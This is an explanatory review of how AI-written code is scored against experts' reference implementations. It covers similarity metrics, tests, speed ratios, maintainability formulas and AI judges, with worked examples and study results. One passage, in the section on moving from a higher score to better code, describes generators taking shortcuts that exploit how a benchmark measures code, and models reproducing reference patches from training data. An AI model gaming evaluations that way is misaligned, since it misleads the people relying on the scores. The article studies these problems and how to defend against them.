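# Scoring AI-written code against expert implementations: does a higher score mean better code?

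## What does it mean to score code against an expert's implementation?

A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems that write software, and companies report the scores when they release a new model. In many benchmarks, a programmer has already solved each task, and that solution sets the standard. The AI system's code earns its score by resembling the programmer's code, passing tests that fit it, or running at least as fast. At first the experts were far ahead. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 software changes that human programmers had already made, and the best model they tried could reproduce the effect of 1.96% of them. AI systems now often score above the experts, but the meaning of such a score is less obvious than it looks.

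A *reference implementation* is the code an expert wrote for a task, or the measured result of running that code. A benchmark's *reference set* is all of its reference implementations, with one or more per task. The *generator* is the AI system whose code is scored. An *agent* is a generator that can run tools, test its code and revise it before submitting. The *metric* is the rule that turns a piece of code, or its behaviour, into a number.

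### Four ways an expert's work enters a score

The oldest method, borrowed from machine translation, measures how closely the text of the generated code resembles the text of the expert's. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional one, and scored closeness from 0 to 1 using the runs of words the two share. Researchers later applied BLEU and several related metrics to code, as Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) recount in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) notes that all metrics of this kind reach their highest value when the candidate equals the reference. So a generator can get the top score by reproducing the expert's code, and almost any departure lowers the score, even one that improves the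 code.

An expert can lose under a similarity metric only when scored against other experts. Papineni's group did this with translators. On about 500 sentences, the same human translations scored 0.3468 against four reference translations and 0.2571 against two. A machine that scored 0.40 against the same four references would have beaten the human only in the sense that its wording was closer to the other translators'.

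Tests are the more common method today. A test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for tests because a great many programs do the same job as a reference implementation but look different, and text matching cannot account for them. They published HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Heisler, Reisinger and Fischer (2025), in *Evaluating SAP Joule for Code Generation*, described testing as the de facto standard for evaluating new code-writing models.

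In SWE-bench the tests come from the expert too. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the expert's fix, and kept only tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This selection guarantees that the reference implementation passes. A generator's patch (its set of edits) is scored on whether it passes all the tests for a task, so on any one task the generator can at best tie with the expert.

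Newer benchmarks use the same safeguard. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) checks that the original developers' code passes the exact list of tests for every released task. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) requires the same of a machine-written reference, and also requires that a deliberately incomplete solution fail. *MLOps-Bench* uses the reference to show that the task is feasible and the tests work, not as a target to surpass.

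Patches with the same score can differ greatly in quality. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports a manual comparison of 251 passing patches, all from one agent running on GPT-4, with the experts' patches for the same problems. Fifteen were more comprehensive than the expert's and 32 were incorrect, although all 47 had received the same mark.

If a score is the ratio of the agent's result to the expert's, code can score higher than the expert's. Optimisation benchmarks, in which the task is to make existing code run faster, usually use such a ratio. *PerfAgent* (2026) divides the agent's speed-up over the original code by the expert's. If the original program takes 12 seconds, the expert's version 4 and the agent's version 3, the expert's speed-up is 3, the agent's is 4 and the ratio is 1.33. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses expert changes to existing software as the target in 102 such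 tasks, but its main metric counts a task as solved once a correct patch reaches 95% of the expert's speed. Under this pass mark, ratios of 0.95 and 3.0 count the same, so *GSO* reports raw speed-ups separately to show performance beyond the expert's.

The apparent size of a lead also depends on the formula. For one numerical task in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the benchmark's builders wrote a reference implementation that ran 21.18 to 22.22 times as fast as the supplied code. An agent's submission ran 25.86 to 26.33 times as fast. Dividing the agent's speed-up by the reference's gives the agent a lead of about 20%. Dividing the logarithms of the speed-ups, an option the paper suggests, gives about 6%.

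The expert can also be a competitor, whose code is scored with the same metric and under the same conditions as the generator's. The expert's score is the *human baseline*. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a contest against code that researchers had released with their papers, and the best agent cleared every threshold in 58% of its runs. The metric may be a running time, an error rate, or a grade from an *AI judge*, a language model that grades code. The generator can outscore the expert by as much as the scale allows. If the scale stops at 100 and the expert scores 97, the generator can win by at most three points.

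### One function in three versions

A small example shows how far these scores can disagree. The task is to write a Python function that takes a list and returns it without duplicates, with the remaining elements in the order of their first appearance. Suppose the expert writes this:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
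            out.append(x)
    return out
```

Finxter's *How to Remove Duplicates From a Python List?* explains the design. Looking something up in a set takes about the same time however large the set is, so the running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. W3Schools teaches a shorter way, which relies on the fact that a Python dictionary cannot hold the same key twice:

```python
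def dedupe(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

The third version does without the set and searches the output list itself:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    out = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

One crude measure of similarity is the share of the expert's eight lines that a version repeats word for word. The plain-list version repeats five of them, and the dictionary version repeats only the first.

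Suppose the benchmark has five tests, all on lists of numbers or words, and the expert's function and the other two all pass them. The benchmark filters out any test that the expert's function fails, so none of the five can use a list that contains other lists. Python cannot put a list into a set, so the expert's function would stop with an error on that input.

The speed test runs each function on a list of 10,000 different numbers. The expert's function does 10,000 quick look-ups. The dictionary version does as many, but it is faster because its loop runs inside Python's compiled core. The plain-list version compares each number with all the earlier ones, nearly 50 million comparisons in total. For illustration, suppose the dictionary version takes half as long as the expert's function and the plain-list version takes a thousand times as long as the expert's.

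For the shared scale, someone collects ten short lists from working programs and gives a function ten points for each list it handles correctly. Four of the lists contain other lists. Only the plain-list version handles all ten.

| Version | Expert's lines repeated | Tests passed | Speed relative to expert | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 60 |
| Dictionary | 1 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 2 | 60 |
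| Plain list | 5 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 0.001 | 100 |

The expert's version ranks first on similarity and the dictionary version ranks last. All three versions tie on the tests. The dictionary version is the fastest, at twice the expert's speed, and the plain-list version is the slowest. On the ten lists, the plain-list version scores 100 points and the other two score 60 each. The developers of a generator could therefore truthfully claim to beat the expert on speed if it submitted the dictionary version, or on the ten lists if it submitted the plain-list version. Each lead disappears under the other metric, and this kind of advantage is called a *metric-specific bias*.

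None of these rankings is a mistake, because which version is better depends on what the function is for. Dominik V. (2020) proposed on Python's bug tracker that the official documentation warn readers that the fastest way to remove duplicates depends on subtle properties of the elements. A programmer with long lists of numbers should use the dictionary version, while one whose lists contain other lists can use only the third.

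### From a higher score to better code

Whether scoring above the expert means the code is better depends on the metric's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where the thing of interest, such as personality, also can't be measured directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity and 32.4% made a comparison with a human baseline. Only a small part of that sample concerned code. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine coding benchmarks from the reports on three of the newest models. Eight had enough information to analyse. Only two of the eight had an explicit statement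 of the ability they measure, and seven used the share of tasks passed as a metric. Berndt and colleagues note that this does not make any of the benchmarks invalid, but a reader who wants to draw a conclusion about software engineering from the score has to supply much of the argument.

AI-written code can score higher than an expert's implementation without being better if the metric omits something, the expert's implementation is weak or unrepresentative, or the expert and the AI worked under unequal conditions.

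The dictionary version's score has an omission, since its doubled speed doesn't show how it handles lists inside lists. An omission can also let wrong code through. Turning the whole list into a set would be the shortest answer to the task above, but it would be wrong because a set does not keep the order. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found this mistake in a ChatGPT answer to a HumanEval problem that asked for a sorted list. The answer had passed every test. When they gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. More tests would not have helped in one FrontierCS 2 task. Mang and colleagues point out that its final score ranked the largest of the passing circuits first because it ignores circuit size.

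A generator may also find a *shortcut*, a change that raises the score by exploiting how the benchmark measures it, without doing the intended work. The usual defence is to use *held-out tests*, which are tests or workloads that the generator cannot see while it works. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), agents cannot see the reference implementation, the evaluator, or the inputs for the final check. Held-out tests catch code that works only on the visible examples, but they don't measure qualities that nobody thought to test.

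The reference itself may be poor. Liu's group found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. When the score is a speed ratio, a slow reference makes every rival look fast. *Accelerate Bench* does not present its reference solution as the best an expert could do, so the agent's 20% lead is over one competent attempt. A reference can also be good but untypical. In the BLEU experiment, two people translated the same sentences and scored 0.1934 and 0.2571 against the same references. The best of the three machine systems scored 0.0930, below both people, but a system scoring 0.22 would have beaten one and not the other.

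*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools. It proposes testing ordinary adults with at least an upper secondary education, but the rule also applies to experts. Reference implementations from existing projects seldom meet it, because the experts wrote them before the benchmark existed and for other purposes. The model may also have had access to the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a model may reproduce a reference patch from its training data or copy a solution that someone left in the task description.

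A single benchmark can favor the agent in some ways and the expert in others. On GSO, an agent receives a performance test and up to three hours to make the code fast on it. The programmer who wrote the reference implementation never saw that test, which Shetty and colleagues generated afterwards, and had a whole project to maintain. But Shetty and colleagues kept only changes that had produced a significant speed-up, so the agent is compared only with experts' successes.

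## Does code that resembles the expert's code deserve a higher score?

A similarity metric compares generated code with the reference implementation without running either. It measures quality only if code that looks more like the expert's is also more likely to be right. Since 2020, researchers have checked that assumption against programmers' grades and test results. They found weak agreement, which almost disappears on hard problems.

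### Counting shared tokens

BLEU first splits both pieces of code into tokens, the smallest units of a program, such as a name, a number or an operator. A run of *n* neighbouring tokens is an *n-gram*. For each length from one to four, BLEU computes the candidate's precision, which is the share of its n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts at most as often as the reference contains it, so repeating a good token earns nothing. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

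```
BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP = 1               if c ≥ r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)     if c < r
```

Here *c* is the candidate's length in tokens and *r* is the reference's. Without the penalty, a generator could raise its precision by writing only the few tokens most likely to match the reference. Many papers multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the expert's function checks whether a whole number is even, and its one working line is `return n % 2 == 0`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. The table shows scores for three candidates for that line, using only single tokens and pairs to keep the arithmetic short.

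| Candidate | Correct? | Tokens matched | Pairs matched | Brevity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return n % 2 != 0` | No | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| `return not n % 2` | Yes | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| `return k % 2 == 0` (input named `k`) | Yes | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0.71 |

The wrong candidate differs from the expert's line by one operator and gives the wrong answer for every whole number, but it scores 0.71 (the square root of 5/6 × 3/5). `return not n % 2` is correct, because Python treats a remainder of 0 as false and `not` turns that into true. It scores only 0.52, because it has fewer matches and is one token shorter than the reference. When BLEU counts runs of all four lengths, the wrong line scores 0.54 and the correct one scores 0, because the correct line shares no run of four tokens with the reference and the formula multiplies the precisions. Researchers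 have proposed smoothed versions of BLEU that avoid such zeros.

BLEU is biased towards shared names. In the renamed version, calling the input `k` lowers the score exactly as much as reversing the test does. BLEU also penalises code that is more concise than the expert's, and it gives credit for phrases that most programs in a language contain.

Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, collected 3,117 pairs of Python programs in which looks and behaviour diverge. In one example, changing a single `!=` to `==` in a function that checks for palindromes left the text 99% similar by their measure but reduced the similarity in behaviour to zero. A rewritten version that behaved identically looked only 48% similar. They also tested CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU that ignores the n-grams most programs share, and found that it lost 95.3% of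 its ability to tell equivalent programs from different ones when looks and behaviour diverged.

The same thing happens with code that nobody wrote to get a misleading score. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for HumanEval answers by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. On the four tasks they plotted, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlapped considerably.

BLEU can even rank a worse model above a better one, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. Their benchmark has about 23 human solutions per problem, and they scored each answer against the closest one. On competition problems, the hardest group, a small version of GPT-2 got a higher BLEU score than the much larger GPT-Neo (30.2 against 29.3) but passed fewer of the tests (4.4% against 6.5%). GPT-Neo also got a higher BLEU score on competition problems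 than on introductory ones, although it passed fewer of the tests on competition problems (6.5% against 14.7%).

### Comparing structure and learned representations

In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) tried to repair BLEU by adding information about how programs work. Their metric is a weighted sum of four parts:

```
CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × keyword-weighted match
         + γ × syntax-tree match + δ × data-flow match
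```

The keyword-weighted match compares single tokens but gives the language's keywords, such as `return` and `int`, five times the weight of other tokens. For the syntax-tree match, a parser turns each program into a tree that shows how its parts nest, and the score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate, ignoring names. The data-flow match links each value to the variable it comes from, replaces variable names with neutral labels, and computes the share of these links in the reference that also occur in the candidate. Ren and colleagues first weighted all four parts at 0.25, but ended up recommending 0.4 each for the syntax-tree and data-flow matches and 0.1 for each of the other two.

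In one of their examples, a function should compute an average, but the candidate returns the wrong variable. BLEU gives it 95.47 out of 100 and the tree match gives it 100. Only the data-flow match, which CodeBLEU adds to BLEU, detects the error. In another example, the candidate lacks a closing brace, so it would not compile. Its BLEU score is 75.43, and the other three parts of CodeBLEU are 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67. The four parts average 69.73, so its CodeBLEU score is less than six points below its BLEU score.

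CodeBLEU also fails to separate the correct line from the wrong one in the even-number example. Replacing `==` with `!=` leaves the shape of the tree and the flow of data unchanged, so the wrong line gets full marks on both. So does the correct line with the renamed variable, and the two tie again. `return not n % 2`, which is also correct, loses points because its tree is different. CodeBLEU is biased towards long code as well as towards the expert's structure. The tree and data-flow matches divide by the number of pieces in the reference, so a candidate that contains all of them plus fifty unnecessary lines loses nothing on these two parts, which carry 80% of the recommended weight.

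*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) replaces exact matching with a measure of how similar tokens are. It uses CodeBERT, a neural network that learned from large amounts of code by filling in hidden tokens. CodeBERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the code around it. The metric runs the network on the reference and the candidate separately, each preceded by the task description, then discards the vectors for the description and for punctuation. It compares each remaining candidate token with each remaining reference token by the angle between their vectors. Precision averages the best match in the reference for each candidate token, and recall averages the best match in the candidate for each reference token. The final score combines the two.

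CodeBERTScore can give credit to code that is worded differently from the reference. In one Java example, the reference returns the position of an item in a list. BLEU gives a higher score to a function that only reports whether the item is there than to one that finds the position with a different kind of loop. CodeBERTScore gives the higher score to the function that finds the position.

But similar vectors do not guarantee the same behaviour. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the matching with `os.rmdir(folder)` and `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, which they present as two ways to achieve the same goal, but `os.rmdir` fails if the folder has anything in it, while `shutil.rmtree` deletes the folder and all its contents. CodeBERTScore is also biased towards code that is merely typical of its language. Unrelated pieces of Java score 0.78 on average, so a raw score of 0.80 means little. In the paper's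 rescaled version, 0.80 becomes 0.09.

### Do the scores agree with programmers?

The early evidence for CodeBLEU looked strong. Ren and colleagues tested it on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. Ten programmers graded the systems' outputs from 1 to 5. CodeBLEU's correlations with these grades were 0.977, 0.970 and 0.979 on the three tasks, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. BLEU's were 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923.

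However, each correlation compares the average scores of whole systems, with only four systems for each of the first two tasks and three for bug fixing. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers will have a correlation at least as strong as 0.979, positive or negative, about one time in eight. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good repair. The best bug-fixing system had a BLEU score of 92.80 but an average grade of 2.02 out of 5. A faulty function and its repaired version share nearly all their text, so even a useless repair looks very similar to the right one.

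In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) ran a larger grading study. They took 472 programming questions from Stack Overflow, most of which need one line of Python, and collected answers from five systems. Sixteen programmers (twelve, according to the paper's introduction) graded the answers from 0, for irrelevant, to 4, for a full solution. On average, about 4.5 programmers graded each answer, without knowing where it came from.

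BLEU could not separate the two best systems. A version of tranX, a model built for this kind of task, scored 33.1 and Codex scored 33.0, but the programmers graded them 40.1 and 59.9 out of 100. TranX had trained on answers from the same collection, while Codex had seen three examples, so part of tranX's BLEU score may come from learning the collection's style. CodeBLEU put Codex clearly ahead but could not separate three versions of tranX, which the programmers had given grades ranging from 26.7 to 40.1.

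Evtikhiev and colleagues also tested how large a difference in scores had to be to be trustworthy. Five systems form only ten pairs, so they created artificial systems by replacing between 1% and 30% of a system's answers with better or worse ones. This gave them 81 systems, enough to check thousands of pairs for agreement between the metric and the graders. They concluded that no metric was reliable, at a standard of 95% agreement, when two systems were less than five points apart. On a second dataset, which consisted of program classes for cards in the game Hearthstone, the limit was two points. Papers at the time were claiming progress based on smaller differences.

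Even those limits are too lenient for BLEU. On the Stack Overflow questions, it disagreed with the graders on 12% of the pairs that it placed five to ten points apart, and it became reliable only above ten. On the Hearthstone cards, it disagreed on 27.3% of the pairs that were at least four points apart. The researchers left Codex out of the Hearthstone comparison because it had evidently seen the dataset in training and reproduced the reference implementations, which would have earned it the highest scores on a similarity metric.

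Zhou and colleagues reused the Stack Overflow grades to test CodeBERTScore on individual answers. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that a metric orders correctly, minus the share it orders incorrectly. CodeBERTScore reached 0.517, which means it ordered about 76% of the pairs correctly. ChrF, which counts shared runs of characters, reached 0.470, BLEU 0.374 and CodeBLEU 0.350. CodeBERTScore's tau against test results on HumanEval was 0.553 in Java, 0.422 in Python, 0.327 in C++ and 0.319 in JavaScript. METEOR, an older metric from machine translation, did slightly better in Java and JavaScript. *MATCH* (2025) later reported correlations with correctness of 0.33 to 0.55 for CodeBERTScore and 0.13 to 0.46 for BLEU, depending on the language and the type of correlation.

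In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of ten similarity metrics with human grades. They reused the Stack Overflow and Hearthstone grades and added 189 patches from automatic repair tools, which experienced developers had graded. The table gives Kendall's tau for five of the metrics.

| Metric | Stack Overflow answers | Hearthstone classes | Repair patches |
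|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| ChrF++ (a variant of ChrF) | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

CodeBLEU, which was designed to improve on BLEU, ranks below it on all three datasets. CodeBERTScore no longer leads on the Stack Overflow answers, and its scores on repair patches are almost unrelated to the grades. The 2023 paper had tuned CodeBERTScore's settings for each benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. No similarity metric is best on all three datasets, and an AI judge that the 2025 group built agreed with the graders more closely than any of them on each dataset.

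How well the scores correlate with test results depends even more on the difficulty of the task than on the choice of metric. Zhou, Kim and colleagues also measured this correlation, averaging three correlation measures. On HumanEval's short Python problems, the average was between 0.51 and 0.57 for BLEU, CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore. On 100 competition problems from APPS, it fell to 0.07, 0.16 and 0.02 respectively.

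Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, found a similar failure in decompilation, the translation of machine code back into a higher-level language. They generated 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum from its intermediate results, and had a model from Meta decompile them. They recompiled the model's output, compared it with the original machine code and ran it to check the checksum. For programs compiled without optimisation, 338 of the translations that compiled were correct and 228 were not. BLEU averaged 0.77 in both groups, and CodeBLEU averaged 0.84 for the correct translations and 0.85 for the faulty ones. CodeBLEU did better on optimised programs, averaging 0.80 for correct translations and 0.75 for faulty ones, but the correlation with correctness was only 0.35.

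### What similarity can still do

Similarity metrics remain popular partly because they are easy to use. Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that relied on CodeBLEU, although tests are now more common. BLEU needs only the generated code and the expert's code, whereas testing requires someone to write tests for every task and set up an environment with the right language and libraries. Running generated code can also be dangerous, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment, to stop programs from damaging the host machine or sending data out.

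A similarity metric can also score code that doesn't run. In an example from Evtikhiev and colleagues, the task is to remove empty entries from a Python dictionary. One answer filters the dictionary but has a stray bracket, and another only lists its values. Both fail every test, but a programmer could fix the first in seconds.

The best argument for scoring by similarity is that it can rank systems of very different quality. When BLEU scores for two systems differed by more than ten points on the Stack Overflow questions, BLEU's ranking differed from the graders' in only 0.6% of 1,070 pairs. With gaps that large, the rankings from the study's other five metrics, including CodeBLEU, never differed from the graders'. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark that reports CodeBLEU alongside test results, also found that the two broadly agree when comparing whole models. It treats CodeBLEU as a supplement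 and acknowledges that the metric may penalise correct solutions with a different structure.

This argument does not extend to a comparison with experts. The 1,070 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the artificial systems were mixtures of the same five real ones. Even the best of the five earned only 60 points out of 100 from the graders. The study therefore shows that similarity can be used to distinguish a poor system from a mediocre one. When two systems both write code that nearly always works, the remaining differences are in things like speed, clarity and the handling of unusual inputs, which a similarity metric does not reward.

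Ren and colleagues had programming experts translate the same Java code as the machines. The experts' C# scored 84.75 on CodeBLEU against the C# that the projects' own developers had written, and the best machine scored 82.74. A machine that scored 90 would have beaten the human translators only at resembling the developers' code. It could reach that score by always writing the most typical solution, which tends to be close to many experts' code.

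## Do code-quality formulas and AI judges favour the way AI systems write?

Code-quality formulas and AI judges can score a program without comparing it to a reference implementation, so AI-written code can score higher than an expert's. A formula counts features such as branches and lines, while an AI judge reads the code and assesses it. Both reward particular ways of writing code, and AI-written code differs from experts' code in ways that can raise its score without making it better.

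### What the maintainability index rewards

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a program. For a single function, it equals one plus the number of decision points, such as `if`, `for` and `while` statements. In the opening example, the expert's function for removing duplicates has one loop and one `if`, so its complexity is 3. The dictionary version has no decision points, so its complexity is 1.

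Halstead volume measures size in symbols instead of lines. It divides a program's symbols into operators, such as `%`, and operands, such as variables and numbers. The volume is the total number of symbols multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct symbols. If `return` counts as an operator, `return n % 2 == 0` has six symbols, all different, and a volume of 15.5. The equivalent `return not n % 2` has five, also all different, and a volume of 11.6. By volume, the second line, which BLEU penalised, is the simpler of the two.

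The maintainability index combines these measures with length. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, give the standard version, in which *V* is Halstead volume, *C* is cyclomatic complexity and *L* is the number of lines of code:

```
MI = 171 − 5.2 × ln V − 0.23 × C − 16.2 × ln L
```

A higher score is supposed to mean that the code is easier to maintain. Suppose a function has a volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10 and 50 lines, and half of those lines check the input for missing or impossible values. Someone deletes the checks, which halves all three numbers:

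```
With checks:     171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4 = 69.4
Without checks:  171 − 32.3 − 1.2 − 52.1 = 85.4
```

The function now fails on bad input, but its score has risen by 16 points. The shorter length accounts for 11.2 of them, the lower volume for 3.6 and the lower complexity for 1.2. Halving the number of lines always adds 11.2 points, whatever the deleted lines did. Volume also tends to grow with length, so the index largely counts length twice.

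The index can't detect a wrong answer either. The wrong answer to the duplicates task, `return list(set(items))`, is as short as the dictionary version, has the same complexity and uses fewer symbols, so it would get the highest score.

Xu and colleagues also define a custom index that adds as many as 50 points for comments. Code with a comment ratio of one fifth gains about 32 points, twice as much as the function above gained by losing its checks. A generator could therefore raise its score on this index just by explaining every step in comments.

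### Was the simpler code safer?

The largest comparison of this kind is *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025). It covers 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions that programmers wrote for nearly 17,000 open-source projects. DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, all far weaker than current models, wrote their own versions from the short descriptions that accompanied the originals. The researchers measured every version and scanned it for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit).

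| Language | Author | Average lines | Average complexity | Functions with a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 12.7 | 3.97 | 5.6% |
| Python | ChatGPT | 6.9 | 2.47 | 8.0% |
| Python | DeepSeek | 5.2 | 2.00 | 8.0% |
| Python | Qwen | 4.5 | 1.84 | 5.7% |
| Java | Human | 13.4 | 3.48 | 3.0% |
| Java | ChatGPT | 8.4 | 2.35 | 8.2% |
| Java | DeepSeek | 6.7 | 1.83 | 19.6% |
| Java | Qwen | 6.1 | 1.90 | 6.1% |

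In both languages, all three models wrote shorter, less complex code than the humans, so the maintainability index would tend to favour the models' code. But the human code had the fewest vulnerable functions in both.

Neither simple nor complex code is reliably safer. DeepSeek's and Qwen's Java functions had almost the same complexity, but DeepSeek's were three times as likely to be vulnerable. Qwen wrote the shortest code of the three models and had the fewest vulnerable functions.

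The scanner also found different types of vulnerability in human and AI code. In Python, it found 13,419 places where ChatGPT's code might let an attacker run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human code. However, the most common warning about human Python was a failure to check for unusual conditions, which came up 13,157 times, against 1,539 for ChatGPT, so the humans had not written all the checks that the models left out. The warnings also varied in severity. About 62% of those about DeepSeek's Java concerned sensitive information in log files or leftover debugging code.

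The researchers also ran general-purpose checkers, which look for likely mistakes and bad habits. AI-written code often had unused inputs and leftover debugging messages. Human code more often had tangled control flow and, in Java, error handling that was too broad. ChatGPT's code had the fewest warnings in Python, while Qwen's had the fewest in Java but the most in Python.

The programmers knew the project around each function, while the models saw only a description of about 26 tokens and, in two cases, the function's first line. A short answer may therefore be incomplete. The researchers did not run the functions, so the study can't show how many worked. Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that low complexity may be a sign of missing logic or poor handling of unusual cases.

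Xu and colleagues got a different result for complexity in Python. They asked eleven models to solve 200 programming-contest problems, 32 times each, and compared the answers with people's submissions from before 2020. All but one of the models wrote less complex code than the humans in C and C++, but all of them wrote more complex code in Python. The different human baselines probably explain much of the disagreement with Cotroneo's group. A contest submission is a complete program that only has to pass the contest's tests, whereas a function from a working project may have to handle every input the rest of the project passes to it.

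In the contest study, two formulas also gave conflicting results for the same programs. Human-written Python had the lowest complexity score but the second-lowest maintainability score. The models did well on a third measure, "estimated bugs", but the name is misleading because the formula uses only counts of operators and operands.

Another 2025 study, by Jamil, Abid and Shamail, compared GPT-4's answers to HumanEval with the benchmark's reference solutions. Qt's *Code Quality*, a critical summary by a software company, reports that among the functions GPT-4 got right, its code had fewer lines in about 47% of cases and lower complexity in about 34%. Qt points out that the study gives the share of cases in which GPT-4's code scored better but not the share in which it scored worse, so the human code may have been shorter more often. Qt also objects to how the study combined its metrics into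 a single verdict. If several metrics measure nearly the same thing, the verdict counts it several times.

### Names and style

Xu and colleagues found that models also tend to use longer, more descriptive names than people, with words joined by underscores. Where a human contestant wrote `ml`, a model wrote `max_length`. Most models also avoid single-letter names and names that end in a digit. In Cotroneo's Java sample, function names averaged 14 characters in human code and about 19 in ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's, but Qwen's were no longer than the humans'.

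People's code is moving in the same direction. Xu and colleagues examined more than 22,000 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers and found that the share of Python function names written with underscores rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the trends in the study began before AI assistants were common, so the models may have sped them up without causing them. Even so, a reference set collected from recent projects may contain AI-influenced code, which would make it a less independent standard for judging AI-written code.

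The formulas above ignore all this. Replacing `ml` with `max_length` throughout a program doesn't change its complexity, volume or number of lines, but an AI judge does read the names.

### Do AI judges prefer AI-written code?

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to write functions and then to judge their own code, each other's and that of human programmers. The judge saw a description of the task and one function, and had to say whether the function was correct. The researchers compared the verdicts with test results, using a bias coefficient:

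```
bias = (functions accepted − functions that pass the tests) / all functions judged
```

If a judge accepts six functions out of ten and only four pass, its coefficient is 0.2. A positive coefficient means the judge accepts too many functions, and a negative one means it accepts too few. An inaccurate judge can still have a coefficient of zero. If it rejects five correct functions and accepts five wrong ones, the errors cancel out. The table shows the Java results for the five most reliable judges.

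| Judge | Its own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.35 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.14 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.36 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.41 to 0.53 | −0.27 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.29 to 0.43 | −0.42 |

The judges showed little sign of favouring their own code. Only GPT-4-turbo rated its own code more generously than every other model's, and Crupi and colleagues found the effect statistically significant but negligible in size. Three judges rated their own code less generously than any other model's.

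Much of the large gap between the coefficients for AI and human code comes from the study's design. The researchers had removed every problem whose human solution failed the tests, so all the remaining human functions were correct. A judge can't be too generous to code that is always correct, so its coefficient for human code can only be zero or negative. If a judge accepted half of all functions at random, its coefficient would be 0.30 for a model with 20% of its functions passing and −0.50 for the human code. Such a judge has no preference between AI and human code, yet its coefficients are close to the pattern in the table.

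A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all the correct Java functions but only 53% of the human-written ones, so it must have accepted more than 72% of the models' correct functions. This could be a preference for AI-written code, and Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code may seem less natural to a model. It could also be because the human solutions cover every problem, while the models' correct solutions probably come mostly from the easier ones, which are also easier to judge.

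None of these judges was good at the task. GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, accepted half of the wrong Java functions. Its verdicts also depended on style. The researchers took functions that it had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for instance by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

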